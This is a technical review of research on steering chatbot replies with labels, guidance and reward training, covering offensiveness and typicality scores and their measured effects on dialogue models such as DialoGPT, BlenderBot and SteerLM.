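
### Requests that the data doesn't cover

A label can be informative on average and still fail at the setting that a user wants. In Wang and colleagues' data, the average coherence score was 3.64 out of 4, so very few replies were incoherent, and a model has only those few examples from which to learn what a coherence of 0 means. In a polite dataset, high offensiveness scores are similarly rare, and a model may see thousands of lines rated 1 but only a handful rated 5. Mistakes on rare scores also have little effect on the loss, because it is an average over the training data.

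Combinations of labels are harder still. A developer might want a robot that is impatient but scores 1 for offensiveness. If the writers' impatient lines were nearly all rude, the data contains few or no lines with both labels. Where there are none, the data doesn't define $p(y \mid x, a)$, and the training loss is the same whatever the model does with that combination. The model may follow one label and ignore the other, compromise between them, or produce something odd.

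Attributes that vary together also cause problems when the user sets only one of them. If impatient lines in the training data are usually rude, a model that has learned the data perfectly will respond to a request for impatience with lines that are also rude. The developer sees the rudeness as a side effect, but the model has predicted its training data correctly. Helpfulness and correctness in Wang and colleagues' data are an extreme case. Their correlation is 0.94, so the data contains few examples of replies that are high on one and low on the other.

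### Turning up the label

If a label has a weak effect, software can exaggerate it during decoding. The best-known method is classifier-free guidance, which researchers first developed for image generators. The software runs the model twice for each token, once with the label and once without, and extends the difference between the two predictions:

$$\log \hat p(y_i) = \log p(y_i \mid y_{<i}, x) + \gamma\big[\log p(y_i \mid y_{<i}, x, a) - \log p(y_i \mid y_{<i}, x)\big]$$

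up to a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Here $y_i$ is the next token, $y_{<i}$ is the reply so far and $\gamma$ is the guidance strength. At $\gamma = 0$ the label has no effect, at $\gamma = 1$ the result is the ordinary conditional model, and above 1 the effect is stronger than in the training data. For a whole reply, the aim is roughly

$$\hat p(y \mid x, a) \propto p(y \mid x)\, p(a \mid x, y)^{\gamma}$$

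This is the Bayes formula with the second factor raised to a power. The method gets its name because it uses the ratio of the model's own two predictions in place of a separate classifier's estimate of $p(a \mid x, y)$.

Guidance can raise accuracy above the limit set by careless authors. In the example with 80% accuracy, the odds of getting the right tone are 4 to 1. If a single word settles the tone, guidance changes these odds to $4^\gamma$ to 1, so the model gets the tone right 94% of the time at $\gamma = 2$ and 98% at $\gamma = 3$. If the model ignores the label, however, the two predictions are identical and the bracket is zero, so increasing $\gamma$ changes nothing.

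Sanchez, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*, applied the method to text, including instructions about tone. Told to respond enthusiastically to a question about the Cambridge Analytica scandal, the small chatbot GPT4All gave a plain summary. With $\gamma = 5$, it began "Oh my goodness! What a scandal!" In a blind comparison with 611 votes, people thought the guided reply followed the instruction better 75% of the time at $\gamma = 3$, the best setting, and found it about as relevant to the question as the ordinary reply. They found guided replies less relevant from $\gamma = 4$ upward. When judging the instruction, voters chose only which reply followed it better, not whether the tone was about right, so a reply that was far too enthusiastic could still win on that measure.

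Guidance can amplify everything the model associates with the label. If "impatient" also makes insults more likely, a higher $\gamma$ makes them more likely still. *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (2025) describes the same problem in image generators, where a single strength setting also exaggerates features that nobody asked to change, and proposes separate strengths for separate groups of attributes. Guidance can also raise the scores of rare words too much. If the model gives a strange word a probability of 0.0001 without the label and 0.001 with it, the ratio is 10, and at $\gamma = 3$ the word's score grows a thousandfold, to 0.1. At such low probabilities, the ratio may well reflect estimation error. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) addresses this by blocking words whose probability is too low under the normal prompt.

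Replies also become less varied, and each token takes about twice the computation. *Guidance Contrastive Token Credit Assignment for Discrete Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that large language models don't commonly use the method when generating text.

Zhou, Wang and Van de Cruys (2026), in *Commitment Before Realization*, worked out when guidance helps. They studied models that start with a row of blanks and fill them in over many steps, instead of writing from left to right. Let $\delta$ be the difference in the bracket above, and let $q$ be the chance that the text will meet the requirement if the model finishes it without further guidance. For a small extra amount of guidance $w$ (which corresponds to $\gamma - 1$), one guided step changes the chance of success by about

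$$w \,\mathrm{Cov}(\delta, q)$$

The covariance is positive when the options that guidance favours also tend to lead to success. If the model associates "excited" with exclamation marks but readers don't find them exciting, guidance mostly just adds exclamation marks. In tests on 13 kinds of task with checkable requirements, every task included some prompts that needed guidance, some that succeeded without it, some that failed either way and some that guidance harmed. A single strength setting for a whole chatbot will therefore be wrong for some of its conversations.

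### Filtering, rewards and the value of bad examples

Suppose a developer wants only inoffensive replies. The developer could delete the offensive lines and train on the rest, or keep every line, label it and always request "inoffensive". With unlimited data and perfect training, the two models would be identical, because both would learn $p(y \mid x, a)$ for the same $a$.

Filtering and conditional training differ when data is limited. A filtered model never sees "You're useless at this", so it learns nothing from that line about maps, players or lost rounds. A conditional model learns from the line, and can also learn that "useless" goes with a high offensiveness score when it describes the player and a low one when it describes the map. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) argue in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* for keeping undesirable text in the training data, on the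 grounds that filtering harms a model's abilities and makes its training text less diverse. Their comparison doesn't cleanly test this argument, because they filtered out whole documents but labelled single sentences, and the finer labels might themselves have helped.

Keeping the bad examples also leaves the model able to produce rude dialogue, and it will do so if the label is wrong or a user changes it.

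Reward training looks very different, but its ideal result has almost the same formula. If training did nothing except maximise a reward $r(x, y)$, the best model would give the top-scoring reply every time. In practice, developers add a penalty for moving away from the original model $p(y \mid x)$, and the new model $\pi$ maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(x, y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,p(y \mid x)\big)$$

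where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. As Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, explain, the best possible model is then

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z}\, p(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x, y)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The proof is short. The objective equals $\beta \log Z - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \| \pi^*)$, and since $Z$ doesn't depend on $\pi$, the maximum comes when the divergence is zero.

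If two replies have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and rewards of 1 and 2, the second reply's probability rises to 64% at $\beta = 1$ and approaches 100% as $\beta$ shrinks towards zero. If the reward is $\log p(a \mid x, y)$, the formula becomes the Bayes formula at $\beta = 1$ and the guidance formula with $\gamma = 1/\beta$ otherwise. So reward training, conditioning and guidance can all have the same target distribution, though only conditioning and guidance leave the label adjustable.

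### What the theory can't settle

The formulas describe a model that has learned its data perfectly. A network with 345 million parameters may not learn that well from about eight lines for each combination of situation and affect. It might miss a real but weak connection between label and wording, or memorise the lines and learn a false one.

They also treat the labelled data as the model's only source of knowledge. Before fine-tuning for the map game, GPT-2 had already been trained on a lot of text containing the word "impatient", and it may have learned to associate the word with short, irritable sentences. A label can therefore change the output even if the fine-tuning data gives the model no reason to use it. Modern chatbots are trained extensively to follow instructions, so they are likely to respond to "sound impatient" without any labelled dialogue.

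Mutual information also measures how well a label predicts words, but readers may not notice the difference those words make. A model could lower its loss by learning that excited lines contain more exclamation marks, and still sound no more excited to the player.

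## Training experiments with scores for ordinary or generic replies

No published study seems to have trained a dialogue model with people's typicality ratings in its input and then changed the number, which is half of what Nyberg and colleagues proposed. The closest studies use proxies for typicality, mainly how common the words in a reply are. *HelpSteer* (2023) put people's creativity ratings in the input but set creativity to 0 whenever the model wrote replies, so its results don't show what a higher setting would do.

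### Word rarity as an input

The fullest test of a setting that controls how generic replies are is *What makes a good conversation?* by See, Roller and colleagues (2019), which predates chatbots that could follow written instructions. They trained a small neural network to make small talk in the role of an invented person, first on 2.5 million exchanges from Twitter and then on 8,939 conversations between crowd workers playing such roles. The model often gave replies like "I like all kinds of music", which suit almost any conversation about music and add little to it.

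The researchers measured how specific a reply was by how rare its words were. If $c_w$ of the $R$ replies in the data contain the word $w$, its inverse document frequency is

$$\mathrm{IDF}(w) = \log\frac{R}{c_w}$$

They rescaled this so that the most common word gets 0 and the rarest gets 1, then averaged the scores of the words in each reply. For example, in a set of 100,000 replies where the most common word appears in 50,000 and the rarest in one, a word that appears in 100 replies gets 0.57.

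In this form of conditional training, a formula rather than a human rater scored how specific each training reply was. The replies were then divided into ten equal-sized groups, from the most generic (0) to the most specific (9), and the model received the group number along with the conversation. At run time, the operator picks one number for the whole chat.

For comparison, they also used weighted decoding, with rarity as the word feature and $k$ as its weight:

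$$\text{score}(w) = \log p(w \mid \text{text so far}) + k \cdot \text{rarity}(w)$$

A weight of 4 multiplies the probability of the rarest words relative to the most common ones by about 55, and a weight of 8 multiplies it by about 3,000.

One test input was "Yes, I'm studying law at the moment". With no weight, the model generated "That sounds like a lot of fun!", and a weight of 3 added "How long have you been studying?" A weight of 7 produced "I majored in practising my spiritual full time philosophy test", a weight of 10 produced a jumble of words from several languages, and a weight of −5 produced only "Oh". Conditional training produced a much narrower range of replies, from "Sounds like you are a great person!" at level 0 to "That sounds like a rewarding career!" at level 8, but every reply made sense.

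### What the raters preferred

See and colleagues tested 28 versions of their chatbot. More than 100 crowd workers chatted with each version for six turns, then rated it on eight questions, such as how much they had enjoyed the conversation (engagingness) and how often the replies made sense. The researchers then adjusted the scores for harsh and lenient raters.

The biggest improvement came from stopping the chatbot from repeating itself, which raised engagingness from 2.29 to 2.82 out of 4. They kept this correction in all the specificity tests:

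| Setting | Word rarity | Replies with a question | Engagingness | Making sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No specificity control | 0.18 | 50% | 2.82 | 3.58 |
| Decoding weight −10 | 0.11 | 34% | 2.41 | 3.28 |
| Decoding weight −4 | 0.15 | 45% | 2.76 | 3.52 |
| Decoding weight 4 | 0.21 | 46% | 2.96 | 3.54 |
| Decoding weight 6 | 0.25 | 39% | 2.91 | 3.41 |
| Decoding weight 8 | 0.40 | 27% | 2.39 | 2.87 |
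| Trained level 0 | 0.15 | 49% | 2.93 | 3.61 |
| Trained level 2 | 0.18 | 51% | 2.74 | 3.47 |
| Trained level 4 | 0.19 | 29% | 2.80 | 3.46 |
| Trained level 7 | 0.22 | 17% | 2.91 | 3.55 |
| Trained level 9 | 0.25 | 9% | 2.78 | 3.51 |
| People | 0.21 | 29% | 3.04 | 3.68 |

With weighted decoding, engagingness peaks at a weight of 4, where the chatbot's words are about as rare as those people use. The score is only 0.14 higher than with no control, and each score is uncertain by about 0.1. Results were clearer in a second experiment, where crowd workers read two conversations side by side and chose the more interesting speaker, with roughly 300 judgements per comparison. They preferred the chatbot with weighted decoding to the one without specificity control 75.5% of the time at a weight of 4, and 84.1% of the time at a weight of 6. They preferred the chatbot trained to follow specificity levels,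 set to level 7, only 56.2% of the time.

Conditional training controlled word rarity, which rose at every step from level 0 to level 9. Engagingness didn't rise with it, and the most generic level scored as well as any other. At level 9, the model had almost stopped asking questions. Questions between strangers mostly consist of common words, so the model probably learned that specific replies are seldom questions. Raters liked questions, and the most engaging version, which scored 2.99, used a separate control to put them in about 66% of replies. The loss of questions may therefore have cancelled out any gain in engagingness from less generic replies. See and colleagues expected a chatbot with both controls to do better still, but didn't have the time or budget to test one.

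They also tried to control how closely a reply related to the other person's last remark. Conditional training failed at this because the model learned only a very weak connection between the relatedness score and the reply. Weighted decoding could force related words into the text, but no weight made the conversation more engaging. The researchers concluded that their model could learn properties of the reply alone, such as whether it contains a question mark, but not how the reply relates to the conversation.

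That is discouraging for a typicality score, since typicality depends on how a reply relates to its context. "Goodbye" is ordinary after a game but strange in the middle of one. However, the 2019 network was tiny by present standards, and current models are far better at relating a reply to its context.

### Rare words, odd remarks and nonsense

Word rarity is a crude measure of how typical a remark is. In the map game, "Ouagadougou is the capital of Burkina Faso" is an ordinary remark even though it contains several rare words, while "Portugal was feeling shy" is odd even though most of its words are common.

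Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Death of the Novel(ty)*, compared a similar proxy, n-gram novelty, with 8,618 judgements from expert writers on passages by people and by AI. N-gram novelty counts short word sequences that don't occur in a large body of existing text. Novel sequences were somewhat more likely to strike the experts as creative, but about 91% of the expressions in the most novel quarter did not. In text from open models, more novel wording also tended to fit its context less well. *GENIE* (2026) reports that existing automatic measures of novelty, diversity and creativity either respond to unrelated properties or change when the text is only paraphrased.

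A chatbot's replies work best between the two ends of a typicality scale, because the most typical replies are dull and the least typical are off topic or make no sense, as with the jumble of languages at a weight of 10. The best point depends on the situation, since a player who has just lost may enjoy a strange joke while a player who asks for the rules wants a plain answer. *Beyond Divergent Creativity* (2026) handles the tradeoff between novelty and relevance in a word-association test by counting a model's novelty only if its words fit the cue better than random words would.

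On Nyberg and colleagues' typicality scale, a nonsensical line gets 0 and a very unusual line gets 1, so a model trained on these scores would learn to treat gibberish and surreal jokes as similar. Averaging the ratings makes them even harder to tell apart. If three raters give a strange joke a 4 and two mark it as nonsense, it gets 2.4, about the same as a line that everyone understands and finds slightly unusual. Developers could avoid this by recording nonsense separately and leaving those lines out of the typicality average.

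### Why preference training favours the typical

Since 2019, most chatbots have gone through training on human preferences, and this may already have moved them towards the typical end. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that people who compare replies tend to favour familiar text even when it is no better, a tendency they call typicality bias. They write the reward that a reply $y$ earns in context $x$ as

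$$r(x, y) = r_{\text{true}}(x, y) + \alpha \log p(y \mid x) + \epsilon(x)$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the reply's real usefulness, $p(y \mid x)$ is its probability under the model before preference training, and $\epsilon$ is noise. If $\alpha$ is above zero, raters give extra credit to probable text.

To estimate $\alpha$, the researchers took 6,874 pairs of replies from the HelpSteer dataset in which raters had judged both replies equally correct, and checked whether the more probable reply got the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate was 0.57 using probabilities from one base model and 0.65 using those from another, both with a standard error of 0.07. Each standard deviation of extra log-probability therefore raised a reply's odds of being rated more helpful by 42% to 47%. In four other datasets, the preferred reply was the more probable one 54% to 62% of the time, although GPT-4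 rather than people judged the replies in one of them.

When two replies are equally correct, the more probable one may still be clearer or better organised. Raters would be right to reward that, so some of the estimated bias may be good judgement.

Putting the biased reward into the formula for the best model under reward training, where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model, gives

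$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto p(y \mid x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\; e^{r_{\text{true}}(x, y)/\beta}$$

The exponent is greater than 1, which makes probable replies more probable and rare ones rarer. Take three equally good remarks after a lost round, with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. If the exponent is 3, these become 89%, 11% and 0.4%. None of the raters needs to dislike the third remark for it to almost disappear. (The measured 0.57 can't go straight into this formula, because Zhang and colleagues estimated it from the average log-probability per token and the formula uses the whole reply.)

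Researchers call the resulting sameness "mode collapse". One model, asked three times for a story that begins "Without a goodbye", wrote each time that a woman named Elara had vanished and her side of the bed was cold.

Fine-tuning on example answers can also reduce diversity, even before preference training. Zhang and colleagues scored the diversity of poems from one family of models at successive stages of training, by how much the poems differed in meaning. The base model scored 45.4%. Fine-tuning on example answers cut this to 20.8%, and preference training then cut it to 10.8%, so the larger drop came before the stage that the formula describes. Collapse isn't inevitable, though, as *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that some models were too varied and that fine-tuning could correct diversity in either direction.

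### Asking for several replies with probabilities

Zhang and colleagues' remedy is to change the prompt. For example, the user asks for five jokes about coffee instead of one, each with its probability, and can add that every probability should be below 0.10. They reason that the most typical answer to a request for a distribution is a varied set, whereas a request for one joke favors the most typical joke.

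In creative writing, this made the output 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as a direct request. Human judges rated the variety of pairs of jokes at 1.83 out of 4 for direct requests and 3.01 for the new method. But asking for five jokes without probabilities scored 2.93, so most of the gain for jokes came from asking for a list. The probabilities helped more with poems, which scored 1.90 for direct requests, 2.07 for lists and 2.39 for lists with probabilities.

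The researchers also tried it in dialogue. One model played a person whom another model was trying to persuade to donate to charity. At each turn, the first model proposed several replies and the software picked one. The donations came closer to those of real people in the same situation, but the wording was still more complex than theirs.

Later tests of the method have had mixed results. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026), a single request for a probability distribution over travel destinations produced about 35 places, while 300 separate requests for one destination produced only two. But *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found the method no better than asking for all the answers at once. On simple questions with many correct answers, GPT-4o's first 100 answers included 92.8% of the correct ones when the prompt just asked for all of them, and 77.6%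 with Zhang and colleagues' original prompt.

The extra variety can also reduce quality. *Creative Priming* (2026) tested four newer models, and on GPT-5.4 the method lowered judged quality from 89.7 to 85.2. Combining it with short creative hints from a second model gave the best overall balance on all four. *PRISM* (2026) introduces a training method for more varied output. It reports that Zhang and colleagues' prompt produced output at most 1.8 points more diverse than its own approach did, and 5 to 8 points worse in quality.

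### An uneven typicality setting

The probability limit in the prompt works somewhat like a typicality setting. When Zhang and colleagues lowered it on Gemini 2.5 Flash, diversity rose. But the limit refers to the model's own estimate of how probable a reply is, and nobody has shown that a limit of 0.01 makes replies seem less typical to people by any particular amount.

A setting based on human ratings would face a further problem if preference training has already made unusual replies very rare. Return to the three remarks after a lost round, and let the third be the shy Portugal line. Assume that a request for low typicality matches this line with a probability of 0.8 and each of the others with 0.04. Bayes' rule then gives:

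| Remark | Before preference training | Before, low typicality requested | After preference training | After, low typicality requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Bad luck. We'll find it next time." | 60% | 21% | 89% | 82% |
| "So close!" | 30% | 10% | 11% | 10% |
| "Portugal was feeling shy." | 10% | 69% | 0.4% | 8% |

The request that makes the first model usually choose the odd line barely changes the second model's choices. A request for high typicality would also have little effect on the second model, because it already gives the most typical remark 89% of the time. An operator might therefore see almost no change over much of the scale, then a sudden jump once the request is strong enough. This is a prediction from the formulas, and further training on rated dialogue could remove the problem.

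The imbalance in real models can be much larger. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) found that when models were asked to choose evenly among several options, more than 94% of the calls returned the same one. For some requests, the most likely option led by over 14 units of log-probability, or odds of more than a million to one. Doubling the temperature, the setting usually raised to make output more random, would still leave odds of about 1,100 to 1. Changing the temperature also mainly varies the wording rather than the meaning, according to earlier research cited in *Controlling the Diversity-Quality Trade-Off of LLMs by Merging Models* (2026).

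The same instruction also affects some models more than others. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) compared originality scores under ten prompts. A prompt that assigned a persona raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 3.50 to 4.26, but Gemini 3 Pro's only from 4.03 to 4.34. A developer who changes models would probably have to recalibrate a typicality setting too.

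### Novelty and creativity scores in recent training

Researchers in 2025 and 2026 have mostly used novelty and creativity scores as filters or rewards rather than as inputs. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes one method that keeps good but rare replies when choosing training examples, and another that rewards novelty and surprise along with usefulness.

*Thinking Outside the (Gray) Box* (2025) proposes rewarding text that is improbable given the prompt but makes the prompt easy to guess. Stock replies fail the first condition, and gibberish fails the second. Training with this reward improved novelty and quality in tests that included poetry and mathematics, but the researchers haven't yet checked whether the score agrees with human judgement.

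Fine-tuning for creativity doesn't work equally well on every model. In *CreativeInstruct* (2026), it raised the share of distinct words from 0.26 to 0.37 in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model but lowered it from 0.22 to 0.20 in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model.

*Roll the dice & look before you leap* (2025) does change the input. It trains small models with a random string, or seed, in front of each example, and the operator varies the output by changing the seed. The method worked surprisingly well on simple artificial tasks. But the seed is unrelated to how typical a reply is, so the operator can't use it to request a less typical one.

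## Training experiments with scores for offensiveness

Researchers have tested the other half of Nyberg and colleagues' proposal, an offensiveness score in the input, far more than typicality. The labels mostly come from automatic classifiers, because conditional training can take hundreds of thousands of labelled replies. In the clearest experiment, from 2020, changing one label from "Safe" to "Unsafe" raised the share of replies flagged by a classifier from 6% to 74%. Most later studies tried only the polite setting, so they provide less evidence of how much the label controls the output.

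### Labels that barely beat an ordinary chatbot

A reply with no rude words, such as "I know, right?", can still be offensive if it endorses an insult. For *Just Say No* (2021), Baheti, Sap and colleagues collected 2,000 threads from the discussion site Reddit and added replies from two language models, DialoGPT and GPT-3. Five crowd workers per thread judged whether each comment was offensive and whether it agreed with the earlier ones. People's replies agreed with offensive comments 42% of the time, but with inoffensive ones only 13% of the time. Both models were nearly twice as likely to agree with an offensive comment as with an inoffensive one. The researchers suspect that Reddit users seldom answer an offensive comment unless they share its view, and that models trained on Reddit therefore learn to agree with offensive comments.

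The researchers wanted to use labels to control whether a reply was offensive and whether it agreed with the comment before it. They trained classifiers on the crowd workers' judgements, ran them over 5 million more threads, and kept about 250,000 replies per experiment for which the classifiers were fairly confident. Around 100,000 of the replies were offensive and 75,000 agreed with the previous comment. The researchers left out disagreement because they had only about 10,000 confident examples of it. As a result, users could not use a label to make the finished model disagree with an insult, although that is often the response they would want.

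Then they fine-tuned DialoGPT in two ways. For conditional training, they put tokens such as "safe" or "neutral" in front of each reply and chose the tokens at run time. For comparison, they fine-tuned other copies only on replies with the desired labels, which is a form of filtering. Two annotators judged replies to 250 threads that ended in an offensive comment:

| Model | Offensive | Agrees with the offensive comment | Plausible as a reply |
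|---|---|---|---|
| DialoGPT | 26.0% | 21.2% | 65.2% |
| Conditional training, set to safe and neutral | 22.8% | 21.6% | 84.0% |
| Fine-tuning on safe, neutral replies only | 18.4% | 17.2% | 77.2% |
| Blender, a larger chatbot trained on polite conversation | 13.6% | 26.0% | 91.2% |

The study's headline results, 29% fewer offensive replies and 19% less agreement with offensive comments, are for the filtered model. The conditional model wrote 57 offensive replies, compared with DialoGPT's 65, a difference small enough to be chance, and it agreed with offensive comments just as often. Blender was the least offensive of the four models but agreed with offensive comments the most, so a developer who checked only for offensive replies would miss this agreement.

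Automatic scores on 500 threads suggest why the labels did so little. With the safe token alone, the conditional model's replies were offensive 29.6% of the time, exactly as often as DialoGPT's. A version trained with the neutral token alone got this down to 17.4%, even though that label is about agreement. But the researchers had taken the examples for the neutral token only from threads where every comment was inoffensive, so this version never trained on the 100,000 offensive replies. Its better manners may come from the cleaner data and not from the token. (The scores are rough, since the offensiveness classifier had an F1 of only 0.49 on DialoGPT's replies.)

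DialoGPT is also an awkward baseline. Its developers had removed threads with offensive phrases from its training data, and fine-tuning on the labelled set reintroduced offensive replies. The share of replies with profanity rose from 5.6% to 9.4% in the version with only the safe token. Suppose that fine-tuning alone would have made 45% of replies offensive, and that the safe token reduced this to 30%. A comparison with DialoGPT, at 30%, would then show no effect, even though the token had a large one. Asking the same fine-tuned model for offensive replies would have shown whether the token had an effect, but Baheti and colleagues' main results cover only the safe and neutral settings.

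### From 6% to 74%

A group at Facebook had already run the missing comparison on its own chatbots. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020), in *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, trained models with 400 million parameters from scratch on Reddit conversations. A classifier marked each reply as safe or unsafe, and the researchers added the verdict to the end of the conversation as a token. They trained another model with style labels from a second classifier, which recognised 215 styles such as cheerful, formal and cruel. Then they set the label by hand and had the models reply to Reddit conversations held back from training:

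| Label | Flagged by a safety classifier | Contains a word from a list of offensive terms |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.1% | 4.2% |
| Safe | 6.1% | 0.9% |
| Unsafe | 74.4% | 22.8% |
| Calm | 3.8% | 2.0% |
| Cheerful | 4.9% | 1.6% |
| Relaxed | 13.0% | 9.3% |
| Angry | 65.7% | 55.8% |
| Hostile | 81.4% | 39.1% |
| Cruel | 85.9% | 37.2% |

The Safe and Unsafe rows are a label-swap test, in which the same model responds to the same conversations with a different token. One safety classifier labeled the training data and another scored the results, so the model may partly have learned what such classifiers tend to flag. This objection applies less to the style labels because they came from a tone classifier, and their effect was even larger.

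The style results matter for the map-game robot because its "impatient and provocative" label is also a style. Calm lowered the flagged share further than Safe did, and Angry raised it greatly, so a tone label can control offensiveness whether or not the developer intends it to. A style's effect doesn't always match its name. The researchers counted Relaxed as a positive style, but its replies contained listed words more than twice as often as replies with no label, perhaps because people swear when they are relaxed on Reddit. Cruel replies contained fewer listed words than angry ones, but the classifier flagged them more often, as one would expect, since a reply can be cruel without using a listed word.

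The model without a label behaves roughly like a mixture of the other two. If a share $w$ of the Reddit replies it learned from were unsafe, the classifier should flag

$$74.4\,w + 6.1\,(1 - w)$$

percent of its output. Setting this equal to 16.1 gives $w \approx 0.15$, and the classifier flagged 16.5% of the replies that people had written in these conversations. So the ordinary model was already behaving itself about 85% of the time. The Safe label could lower the flagged share by only 10 points, while Unsafe raised it by 58. A study that compares just the polite setting with an ordinary model is looking at the smaller of these changes.

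Human judges confirmed only part of the result. The researchers took 180 conversations in which people had tried to goad a chatbot into saying something unacceptable, and three judges rated each model's next reply. With no label, 62.2% of replies were acceptable. The Hostile label lowered this to 21.1%, but the Calm label didn't improve it, with 60.0% acceptable.

One likely reason is that a calm reply can still be offensive. When a user in one of these conversations said they made fun of old people and called them "gross", an ordinary version of the chatbot answered, "Old people are gross, I agree," and then mentioned playing with its dogs. The reply is not angry or hostile, so a label for tone would not screen it out.

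The researchers also added the safety label to a larger chatbot, with 2.7 billion parameters, during fine-tuning. The flagged share on Reddit conversations fell only from 10.0% to 8.0%. The fine-tuning data came mostly from crowd workers making polite small talk, so the model probably saw too few unsafe replies to learn the contrast. A label for replies with no gendered words, such as "he" or "girl", lowered the flagged share to 5.3%. The label's other three settings gave shares between 8.6% and 9.8%, so most of that drop depended on the setting. In the provoked conversations, the no-gendered-words setting made almost no difference, with 55.6% of replies acceptable, compared with 55.0% for the original chatbot.

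Xu and colleagues called their results on labels inconclusive. They recommended a separate classifier that checks both sides of the conversation and changes the subject when it detects something unsafe, for example with "How about we talk about Gary Numan?" The classifier raised the acceptable share from 55.0% to 94.4%.

### A scale from 0 to 9

Safe and Unsafe are the two ends of a scale with nothing in between. Dong and colleagues, at the chip company Nvidia, trained with numbers in 2023, which is closer to what the robot study proposed. Their method, SteerLM, has four steps:

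1. They start with 48,800 conversations from Open Assistant, a public dataset in which volunteers rated replies. They take seven of its attributes, including quality, toxicity and humour, and convert each rating to a whole number from 0 to 9. A language model learns to read a prompt and a reply and write out the scores as text, such as "quality:6,toxicity:0,humor:9".
2. This predictor rescores the same replies, then scores another 348,600 conversations that had no such ratings. Volunteers differ in how strict they are, and a single predictor applies one standard to everything.
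3. A fresh copy of the base model learns to write each reply, given the prompt and the string of scores.
4. The researchers ask the new model for replies with a quality of 9 and other scores drawn from combinations in the training data. The predictor scores what the model actually wrote, and the model trains again on its own replies with these scores attached.

In the last step, the scores describe the reply the model wrote, not the one it was asked for. If the model is asked for a toxicity of 6 and writes something mild, the reply might go back into training with a toxicity of 1. The model then has an accurate example of a 1 but still lacks an example of a 6, so a model whose replies are too polite at the start may learn little more about the upper end of the scale.

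Most of the published results concern overall quality. On 80 varied prompts, GPT-4 scored the 43-billion-parameter version's answers at 104.2% of the total for ChatGPT 3.5, a leading chatbot at the time. Twelve human judges also ranked it first of three systems, although the margins of error overlapped. For every prompt, the researchers set quality and helpfulness to 9 and everything else, including toxicity and humour, to 0.

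Leaving out parts of the method shows which ones improved the replies. Fine-tuning on the Open Assistant replies without any scores reached 79.7% of ChatGPT's points, and adding the volunteers' scores raised this to 96.2%. Later, replacing the volunteers' scores with the predictor's added 4.6 percentage points. Retraining on the model's own replies added 0.5, and *HelpSteer*, a follow-up by much the same team, dropped that step because the gain was so small. The scores clearly helped the model write good replies when asked for good ones, but these results don't show what happens at a toxicity of 6.

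For toxicity, Dong and colleagues ran a separate test on 100 prompts from conversations in which people had drawn highly inappropriate replies from a chatbot. They changed only the toxicity setting and scored the replies with Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier whose scores run from 0 to 1:

| Toxicity requested | Average toxicity score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.063 |
| 3 | 0.086 |
| 6 | 0.096 |
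| 9 | 0.104 |

ChatGPT 3.5 averaged 0.066 on the same prompts. The score rises at every step, so the setting has an effect. But it is badly miscalibrated, as the most toxic setting gives an average of only about 0.1, and more than half of the total rise comes between 0 and 3. The average also doesn't show how individual replies changed. If four replies out of 100 went from 0 to 1 and the rest stayed the same, the average would rise by 0.04, the whole range in the table, but a convincingly toxic game character would need every line to change.

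The other scores may have made the replies less toxic. If those scores stayed at their usual values, the model was asked for a reply that was toxic but also of the highest quality, completely helpful and free of violence. Volunteers building a helpful assistant probably gave few toxic replies top marks for quality.

The humour test used only two prompts. When asked to "tell me a joke", the model told one at a humour setting of 9, but at 6 or lower it said it didn't know any. When asked for a good way to spend a day, it listed activities at low settings, added a reminder to brush your teeth at 6, and answered "By spending it with you, of course!" at 9. The setting works in these examples, but lowering it also stops the model from telling a joke on request, which a serious assistant should still be able to do.

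*HelpSteer* applied the method to new ratings but kept toxicity and humour at 0, so it provides no direct evidence about offensiveness. It does show that such scales can differ in how strongly they affect a single model's replies. Raising the verbosity setting increased the average reply from 422 to 1,125 characters, while raising the complexity setting increased the reading level only from grade 8.5 to 9.1.

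### Labels from the start of training

SteerLM and Baheti and colleagues' chatbot both began as models that had already learned from a great deal of unlabelled text. Korbak and colleagues added the labels during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in experiments published in 2023. A classifier called Detoxify scored every sentence for toxicity, and the researchers put a marker for "good" or "bad" in front of it. They compared this with four other ways of using the same scores:

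| Method | What happens to a toxic sentence |
|---|---|
| Conditional training | The model learns from it, after a "bad" marker |
| Filtering | The researchers delete the whole document if its average score is poor |
| Unlikelihood training | Training makes the sentence's words less probable |
| Reward-weighted regression | The sentence counts for less in training |
| Advantage-weighted regression | The same, but judged against the score that the model expected at that point |

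In reward-weighted regression, for example, each sentence has a weight of $e^{R/\beta}$, where the reward $R$ is minus the toxicity score. With an illustrative $\beta$ of 0.5, a harmless sentence has a weight of 1 and a fully toxic one has a weight of $e^{-2} \approx 0.14$. The model still learns to imitate the toxic sentence, but more slowly, and neither weighted method worked well.

The models were small, with 124 million parameters, and were trained on 3.3 billion tokens of text. Each wrote 4,096 short texts without a prompt, except that the conditional models started from the "good" marker. The average toxicity score was 0.0141 after ordinary training and 0.0011 after conditional training, about a thirteenfold reduction. The conditional model did about as well as the ordinary one on tests of language understanding. The researchers repeated the comparison for two other kinds of unwanted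 text, personal information and badly formatted Python code. Conditional training was the only method that offered one of the best compromises between clean output and ability on all three tasks.

It wasn't always the best on a single measure:

- Filtering produced fewer formatting errors in code and did better on a test of programming ability.
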